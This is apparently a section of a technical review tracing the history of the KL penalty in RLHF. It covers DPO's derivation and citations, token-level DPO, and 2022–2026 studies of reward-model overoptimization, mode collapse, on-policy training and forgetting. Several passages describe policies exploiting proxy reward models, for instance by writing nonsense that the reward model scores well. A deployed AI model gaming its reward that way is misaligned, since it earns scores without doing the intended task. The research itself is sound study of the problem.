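Rafailov and colleagues call the derivation of the optimum straightforward and cite four works for it. Two are general reinforcement learning papers, one by Peters and Schaal (2007) on controlling robots and one by Peng and colleagues (2019). Both train a policy to imitate actions, weighting each action by the exponential of its reward or advantage. The other two are about language models. One is the distribution-matching paper by Korbak and colleagues, and the other is a 2023 paper by Go and colleagues that extends it to other divergences.

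The DPO paper cites Ziegler and colleagues for the overall procedure, the design of the reward model and the penalized reward that PPO maximizes. It cites Jaques and colleagues' papers of 2017 and 2020 for the objective. It doesn't cite either group for the solution to that objective, although Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper includes the formula. However, it does cite Korbak and colleagues, whose paper mentions that formula in a footnote.

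According to the DPO paper's statement of author contributions, Archit Sharma started a discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO, which fits the first two citations. Rafael Rafailov proposed reward models that work one token at a time, as a language model does, and then derived the DPO objective. The paper's stated motivation was the difficulty of applying reinforcement learning to large models. The team was therefore looking for a way to avoid PPO, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had set out to make reinforcement learning work with human judgments.

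### Token-level DPO and Sequence Tutor

The DPO derivation treats a whole output as a single choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, repeat it one token at a time. In the earlier notation for tokens, the optimal values satisfy

Q\*(s,a) = r(s,a) + β·log ρ(a|s) + V\*(sa)

V\*(s) = β·log Σ_a exp( Q\*(s,a)/β )

and the optimal policy is π\*(a|s) = exp( (Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s))/β ). The reward for a finished output arrives with its last token, after which V\* is zero.

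If we divide the first equation by β, substitute the second and write Ψ for Q\*/β, we get the equation for Ψ that Jaques and colleagues used to train Sequence Tutor, with c = β and without the discount they later added. The 2024 paper doesn't mention this match or cite any work by Jaques. It calls the closed form well known and credits Ziebart and colleagues (2008) and Levine's 2018 tutorial. It cites a 2024 paper for using pretrained language models as priors in Q-learning, although Sequence Tutor had used a pretrained melody model this way seven years earlier.

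The two methods use the equation in opposite directions. Sequence Tutor starts from known rewards and adjusts the network until its values satisfy the equation. Token-level DPO treats the network's raw outputs, or logits, as values from the start. Rafailov and colleagues show that any set of logits satisfies the equation for some reward, and training searches for logits whose implied reward agrees with the human comparisons. Adding the same number to all the logits at one step changes the implied values but not the policy, so DPO leaves the overall level of the logits undetermined. Sequence Tutor needs that level because it measures how good the position is and is used to update the values at the previous step.

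Adding up β·log(π\*/ρ) over a whole output leads from tokens back to comparisons. The intermediate values cancel in pairs, leaving only V\* of the prompt, which is β·log Z(x) and drops out of the comparison as before. This would fail with Sequence Tutor's discount factor of 0.5, because part of every intermediate value would remain. Two different outputs pass through different intermediate texts, so these remainders wouldn't cancel in the comparison. OpenAI's choice of γ = 1 in 2019 thus removed an obstacle to DPO that the melody and dialogue models would have faced.

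Rafailov and colleagues tested the token-level reading on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model. In one summary they changed a salary offer to $250,000 and an entry-level job to a management position. Both errors stood out in the token rewards β·log(π/ρ), although the training labels had only ranked whole summaries. This evidence is suggestive but rests on a handful of examples.

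They also tried beam search, which keeps several partial summaries and looks for the most probable complete one. The most probable output under π\* is the one with the highest r + β·log ρ, the same quantity that naïve Q-learning in Sequence Tutor is trained to maximize. Keeping five partial summaries raised the win rate by 10–15% over keeping one. With more than five, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell, which they interpreted as over-optimization of the learned reward.

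### Two readings of the missing step

Ziegler and colleagues do not discuss why nobody at OpenAI took this step in 2019, so any explanation is an inference. They may have overlooked it. The algebra takes a few lines, both equations were in their paper, and Schulman and colleagues had solved for the reward in terms of the optimal policy two years earlier. But Ziegler and colleagues used the formula for π\* only where a classifier supplied the reward, so they had little reason in that experiment to think about recovering an unknown reward from comparisons. Khalifa, Korbak and their colleagues did not take this step either. They made π\* or a similar distribution their explicit target and still trained on weighted samples.

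The other possibility is that the step had little appeal for the team because they wanted a separate reward model and fresh samples. Ziegler and colleagues saw learned rewards for language as important progress toward practical and safe reinforcement learning on real tasks. They worried that a reward model trained only on outputs of ρ would be unreliable on a policy that had moved far from ρ, and they planned to keep collecting labels in batches. A separate reward model can also score outputs for prompts that nobody has labeled. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that PPO used additional unlabeled prompts in their summarization experiment and DPO did not.

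A later result, from the 2024 paper, gives some support to the case for fresh samples. Averaged over the reference model's outputs, β·log(π/ρ) equals −β·KL(ρ‖π), so this average must fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. If developers first fine-tune the reference model on the winning answers, as they often do, even those answers lose probability on average during DPO. The probability goes to outputs outside the training data. Unlike DPO, PPO samples these outputs and scores them with the reward model.

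None of this would have ruled out the direct method in 2019. People could have compared outputs of the new policy after each round of DPO, following the batch schedule that Ziegler and colleagues recommended. Fresh labels mattered least in the style tasks, where labels on the reference model's outputs alone had worked as well as labels collected during training. The second reading therefore better explains why the team wasn't looking for an alternative to the reward model than why it would have rejected one, and nothing in the paper suggests that it considered the option.

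## Tests of the reasons for the penalty and for on-policy training, 2022–2026

The early papers explained the penalty in a sentence or two and rarely tested the reasons for it separately. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used it to keep the reward model's scores meaningful and to preserve variety in the outputs, and later researchers tested both reasons. Others compared training on fresh samples with training on stored ones, which Ziegler and colleagues had not done, or trained reasoning models without a penalty.

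### Keeping the reward model valid

Testing whether the penalty protects against a faulty reward model requires knowing the true reward, and human judgments are too expensive to collect throughout every run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they treated as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked both the gold and proxy scores.

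The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fit the gold score:

Best-of-N: d·(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to samples of up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

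To test the penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a proxy reward model of the same size and varied the penalty coefficient β. At any given KL divergence, the penalized policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalized one but no better gold scores. The gold curves for different values of β coincided, and a larger β only made a run settle earlier along the same curve, which they compare to early stopping. Since the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, they set β to zero in all their other experiments.

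The closed form predicts the higher proxy score, because π\* has the highest proxy reward available at its KL divergence, but it does not predict the gold score. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus an independent error, with both terms normally distributed. If the error has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, 80% of any gain in the proxy score would carry over to the gold score, and the penalized policies should have had higher gold scores too. Gao and colleagues point out that under this assumption the gold score could never fall as the proxy score rises. It did fall, so the proxies' errors must have been more harmful than the assumption allows.

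In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that their result on the KL penalty may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. They mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also already limits how far each update moves the policy, which slows its drift from the initial model. They could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. They also did not report whether a penalized policy and an early-stopped one write similar text when they are at the same distance from the initial model.

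Later work supports the caution about settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) compares two runs that differ only in β. One produced good summaries and the other overoptimized its reward model. This does not contradict Gao and colleagues' result, since the run with the weaker penalty may have moved further along the same curve.

Without a KL penalty, their policies with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters ended at nearly the same divergence from the reference model, but only the larger one overoptimized. This is harder to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The safe divergence evidently does not carry over from one setup to another.

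A penalty may work better if it acts mainly on outputs whose rewards are uncertain. *GARDO* (2025), a method for image generators, penalizes samples more heavily when their reward is uncertain and updates the reference model during training. It matched the best unpenalized method on the reward used in training and kept scores high on rewards not used in training. The 2019 penalty applied at the same rate to every departure from ρ, regardless of how uncertain the reward was.

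If Gao and colleagues' result holds for the earlier models, β mainly let OpenAI choose how far the policy moved from its initial model. Ziegler and colleagues used it this way when they had a controller adjust β to reach a target divergence. The low ratings that Ouyang and colleagues found at β = 0 also fit this explanation, because the unpenalized policy probably moved furthest in a fixed length of training. A penalty was still convenient because it removed the need to guess when to stop training. But getting closer to π\* brought no measurable benefit when the reward was only a proxy.

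### Entropy without a reference model

Ziegler and colleagues had shown on one task that an entropy bonus could not replace the KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün tested this more thoroughly on the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's 2020 project. They trained Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that scores each output against other outputs for the same prompt. One group of runs used the familiar reward r − β·log(π/ρ). The other dropped the reference model and divided the remaining term by the number of tokens |y|:

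r(x,y) − (β/|y|)·log π(y|x)

GPT-4o-mini then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. At 1 billion parameters, the supervised model won 30–35% of comparisons, and well-tuned runs with the KL penalty won 50–55%. At the learning rate that worked well with the KL penalty, every run with an entropy bonus overoptimized. At a tenth of that rate, some runs with the bonus did reasonably well, but so did a run with an entropy coefficient of zero, which won about 50%. The improvement therefore came from the smaller updates rather than the bonus.

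No 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with the entropy bonus beat the supervised model, even at one-twentieth of the learning rate that worked with the KL penalty. Tightening PPO's limit on each update from 0.2 to 0.0001 didn't help. Entropy fell and then leveled off in the good runs but rose in the overoptimized ones.

As in 2019, a policy could raise its entropy by writing nonsense, and the reward model is least reliable on nonsense. Because of the division by length, the test does not exactly cover the plain entropy bonus of 2019, though the failure looks the same. The −β·log π half of the penalty was safe in the early papers only because it was paired with log ρ.

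### The shape of the optimum

A policy may stay close to ρ and still lose most of its variety. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the objective itself often asks for this. Their argument rests on the ratio between two outputs under π\*:

log( π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) ) = log( ρ(y₁)/ρ(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β

If two outputs are equally likely under ρ and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one is e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely under π\* at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a commonly used value. If two outputs earn the same reward, the second term vanishes and they keep the odds they had under ρ, whatever β is. In the three-output example, if the second and third outputs had equal rewards, the second would remain five times as likely as the third at any β.

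When one output has a higher reward but another is more probable under the reference model, β determines which is more likely after training. With the example's original rewards of 1 for the second output and 3 for the third, the two are equally likely at β = 2/log 5, or about 1.24. The second is more likely when β is larger, and the third when it is smaller.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that π\* gives every output a positive probability if ρ does, and takes this as a guarantee against collapse. The proof is correct, but it allows probabilities as small as 10⁻⁴³, which are too small for any user ever to see the output.

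GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case of equal rewards by training Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one of the ordinary runs. That answer was usually 1, which the original model already preferred.

This collapse goes further than the paper's theory predicts. With equal rewards, π\* would keep the original odds between the two answers, so a run that settles on 2 cannot have reached it. Random imbalances in the samples probably pushed the policy toward one answer, and a weak penalty did little to pull it back. The experiment therefore shows an optimization failure as well as the undesirable target the paper describes.

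Their remedy changes the reward so that π\* has the desired shape. They choose a threshold for good outputs, take as an anchor z the good output that ρ considers most likely, and give every good output y the reward

r̄(y) = r(z) + β·( log ρ(z) − log ρ(y) )

Substituting this into ρ(y)·exp(r̄(y)/β) gives ρ(z)·exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for every good output, so the new optimum gives them all equal probability. In the number task, many runs with this reward produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

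The gains were smaller on realistic tasks. On creative questions, the method's answers scored 1.45 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. The average number of distinct answers rose from 3.96 to 4.14, a difference within the margin of error. Adding the method to REINVENT, the 2017 algorithm for generating molecules, raised the number of different high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. A broader measure of structural diversity stayed about the same.

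*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence that training minimizes. It argues that minimizing KL(π‖π\*) concentrates the policy on the safest outputs when the network can't match its target, and that the opposite direction would reward coverage. GX-Chen and colleagues in effect argue that the direction matters little for a model flexible enough to reach the target. The two positions are compatible, and the disagreement is about how close real networks get to the target.

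*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reward term, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each output's reward by the output's probability under the policy. If training treats this ratio as a fixed number, the average update is the same as for imitating a distribution in which each output's probability is proportional to its reward. The policy therefore learns to produce good outputs in proportion to their reward, even if they were rare.

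With β as low as InstructGPT's 0.02, the penalty's entropy term could not have preserved much variety in the model's answers at the optimum, π\*. Any variety that remained more likely came from training that stopped before reaching π\*, or from answers with nearly equal rewards, than from the penalty.

### Fresh samples against stored ones

OpenAI's 2019 and 2022 papers did not compare PPO with training on stored outputs, but several groups did after DPO appeared. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites work by Guo, Tajwar, Xu and their colleagues as suggesting that learning from the current policy's samples often gives better results. Such comparisons can be hard to interpret if the algorithm changes along with the source of the samples.

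In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the DPO loss throughout and varied how often the model generating the training outputs received the latest weights. That model never received them in the offline runs, but did so after every update in the fully online runs and after every 5, 10 or 100 updates in the others. The researchers also ran GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and credits each answer according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

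An automatic checker graded the mathematics answers, and a fixed reward model scored the replies to ordinary user requests. Training used no new human labels, so the experiment tests on-policy optimization rather than online data collection.

On Math500, a set of competition problems, the original model solved 47.4% and offline DPO raised this to 53.7%. Updating the generator every 100 steps raised it to 58.9%, about the same as fully online DPO and GRPO, which both scored between 58% and 59%. The gap between offline and online training was much wider on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model judges replies to user requests. Offline DPO had a win rate of 53.2%, compared with 81.6% with updates every 10 steps, 83.1% for fully online DPO and 75.2% for GRPO.

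In some settings, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model along with the generator, which lets the policy move further than a fixed reference would. Part of the gain in those runs may come from this looser constraint.

The limit on how stale samples can be is less settled. *ReNCE* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with 16 updates between rounds of sampling. A variant with 128 updates and no KL term did significantly worse than the full method. It also did worse than a version that only removed the KL term, so the extra updates did harm. Another study, with a different model and loss, found no harm from 100 updates between rounds.

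Results from image generation suggest an exception when the stored data are unusually good. In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), online DPO beat offline DPO on all five measures. But plain imitation worked better with stored images than with images the model generated during training, because the stored images people had preferred were generally better.

These studies support OpenAI's choice to sample from the current policy, but not its choice of PPO in particular, because the DPO loss did as well or better once its samples were reasonably recent. Judged by how recent its samples were, Sequence Tutor was closer to OpenAI's method than to offline DPO, since it kept adding new melodies of its own to its training data. Offline DPO corresponds more closely to the dialogue work of 2019.

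### Whether on-policy training forgets less

InstructGPT lost some of GPT-3's abilities during PPO training, and a stronger KL penalty did not restore them. In 2025 two groups asked whether training a model on its own fresh samples protects its other abilities, and whether the penalty contributes to this protection.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and tested them on the other tasks, as well as on mathematics and safety. Supervised fine-tuning used correct answers from a larger Llama model, while GRPO used answers from the model being trained. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

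| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
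| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO normally includes a KL penalty, so Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with β = 0 instead of 0.05. The trade-off between gain and loss was about the same, except for the Llama models trained to follow instructions. Imitating correct answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting. Generating a new set of correct answers from the current model at the start of each pass over the data prevented most of the forgetting, without any reinforcement learning.

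Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached a similar conclusion without using a KL penalty in any run. They compared four methods on science questions to separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of using wrong answers as negative examples. The two methods that used fresh samples caused less forgetting, with or without negative examples.

They also found that a model's divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much it forgot. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with handwritten digits, and 71% in language models. Both figures are for KL(ρ‖π), the reverse of the direction the penalty uses. The penalty's direction accounted for 93% in the digit experiment. Chen and colleagues report that the relationship did not always hold in their experiments.

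Shenfeld and colleagues explain the advantage of fresh samples with a theorem. When answers are either right or wrong, an idealized policy-gradient method converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(π‖ρ). If the first two outputs in the three-output example are right and the third is wrong, that policy writes the first 74% of the time and the second 26%, and its divergence is 0.05 nats. A policy that always writes the second output is also always correct, but its divergence is 1.4 nats.

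The policy in the theorem is ρ restricted to correct answers, which is also the limit of π\* as β approaches zero. In theory, on-policy training without a penalty would therefore reach the same policy as training with a vanishingly small penalty. Actual training can give a different result, as the collapse in the task of writing 1 or 2 shows.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that the penalty was not what preserved other abilities, and these findings make that result less puzzling. They don't explain why InstructGPT forgot so much despite on-policy training. On-policy sampling keeps changes small only if small changes can earn the reward. The 2025 experiments used smaller models, automatically checked answers and narrower tasks, while InstructGPT was trained with a learned reward on many kinds of request.

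### Estimating soft values again

Sequence Tutor learned the soft values of the optimal policy, an approach that PPO replaced at OpenAI. In 2025, *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* revived part of it by using outputs of the reference model to estimate β·log Z(x), the soft value of a whole prompt.

Automatically checked answers make this much easier than it would have been in 2019. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference model is correct with probability p, the sum over all possible outputs reduces to

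Z(x) = 1 − p + p·exp(1/β)

A single success rate then determines Z. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the soft value is 0.77. One correct answer in eight samples gives an estimate of 0.79, but 43% of the time there are no correct answers and the estimate is zero. The method therefore suits problems that the reference model sometimes solves.

Ziegler and colleagues could not use this shortcut because their rewards were on a continuous scale, where a few rare outputs could dominate Z. The 2025 estimate also requires only one value per prompt, while Sequence Tutor needed one after every note. It therefore avoids the errors that one-step Q-learning passes from token to token.

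### Reasoning models without the penalty

Many recipes for reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, now leave out the KL penalty. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual argument that the penalty may only hinder learning when a program checks the final answer, because such a program, unlike a learned reward model, remains accurate however far the policy moves. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run a second model.

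Removing the penalty has a moderate effect on benchmark scores. In *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026), removing it raised average scores by 2.4 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.9 points for one with 7 billion, which the paper attributes to better exploration. In *ReNCE*, removing the KL term noticeably lowered the average. However, the paper calls this term a trust-region penalty, which usually means a limit on each step away from a recent policy rather than a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

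The penalty should rarely prevent a model trained to the optimum from solving a problem. The odds of a correct answer under the optimal policy π\* are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(1/β). If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, π\* solves it 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05, but only 2% of the time at β = 0.1. Any harm from the penalty at small β must therefore arise during training, before the model reaches the optimum.

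Longer outputs are one possible reason. If a policy drifts by 0.01 nats per token, the drift adds up to 0.24 nats over a 24-token continuation like those of 2019, and to 100 nats over a 10,000-token solution. At β = 0.01, a penalty summed over the tokens of the longer output would cancel the whole reward for a correct answer. This explanation applies less to programs that average the penalty over tokens.

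Even with a perfect checker, a model's outputs may still become less varied. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) points out that at β = 0 the method reduces to plain REINFORCE, and nothing in the objective preserves diversity. Losing diversity may be acceptable in mathematics, where one correct solution is often enough.

The penalty remains standard when the reward comes from human preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) says that training with a learned reward model typically includes the penalty, which agrees with Lambert's account.

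The early researchers could not have dropped the penalty on the same grounds. OpenAI and the dialogue team had no exact checker for what they wanted. In Sequence Tutor, a program could check every music rule without error, but the rules covered only part of what makes a melody pleasing.
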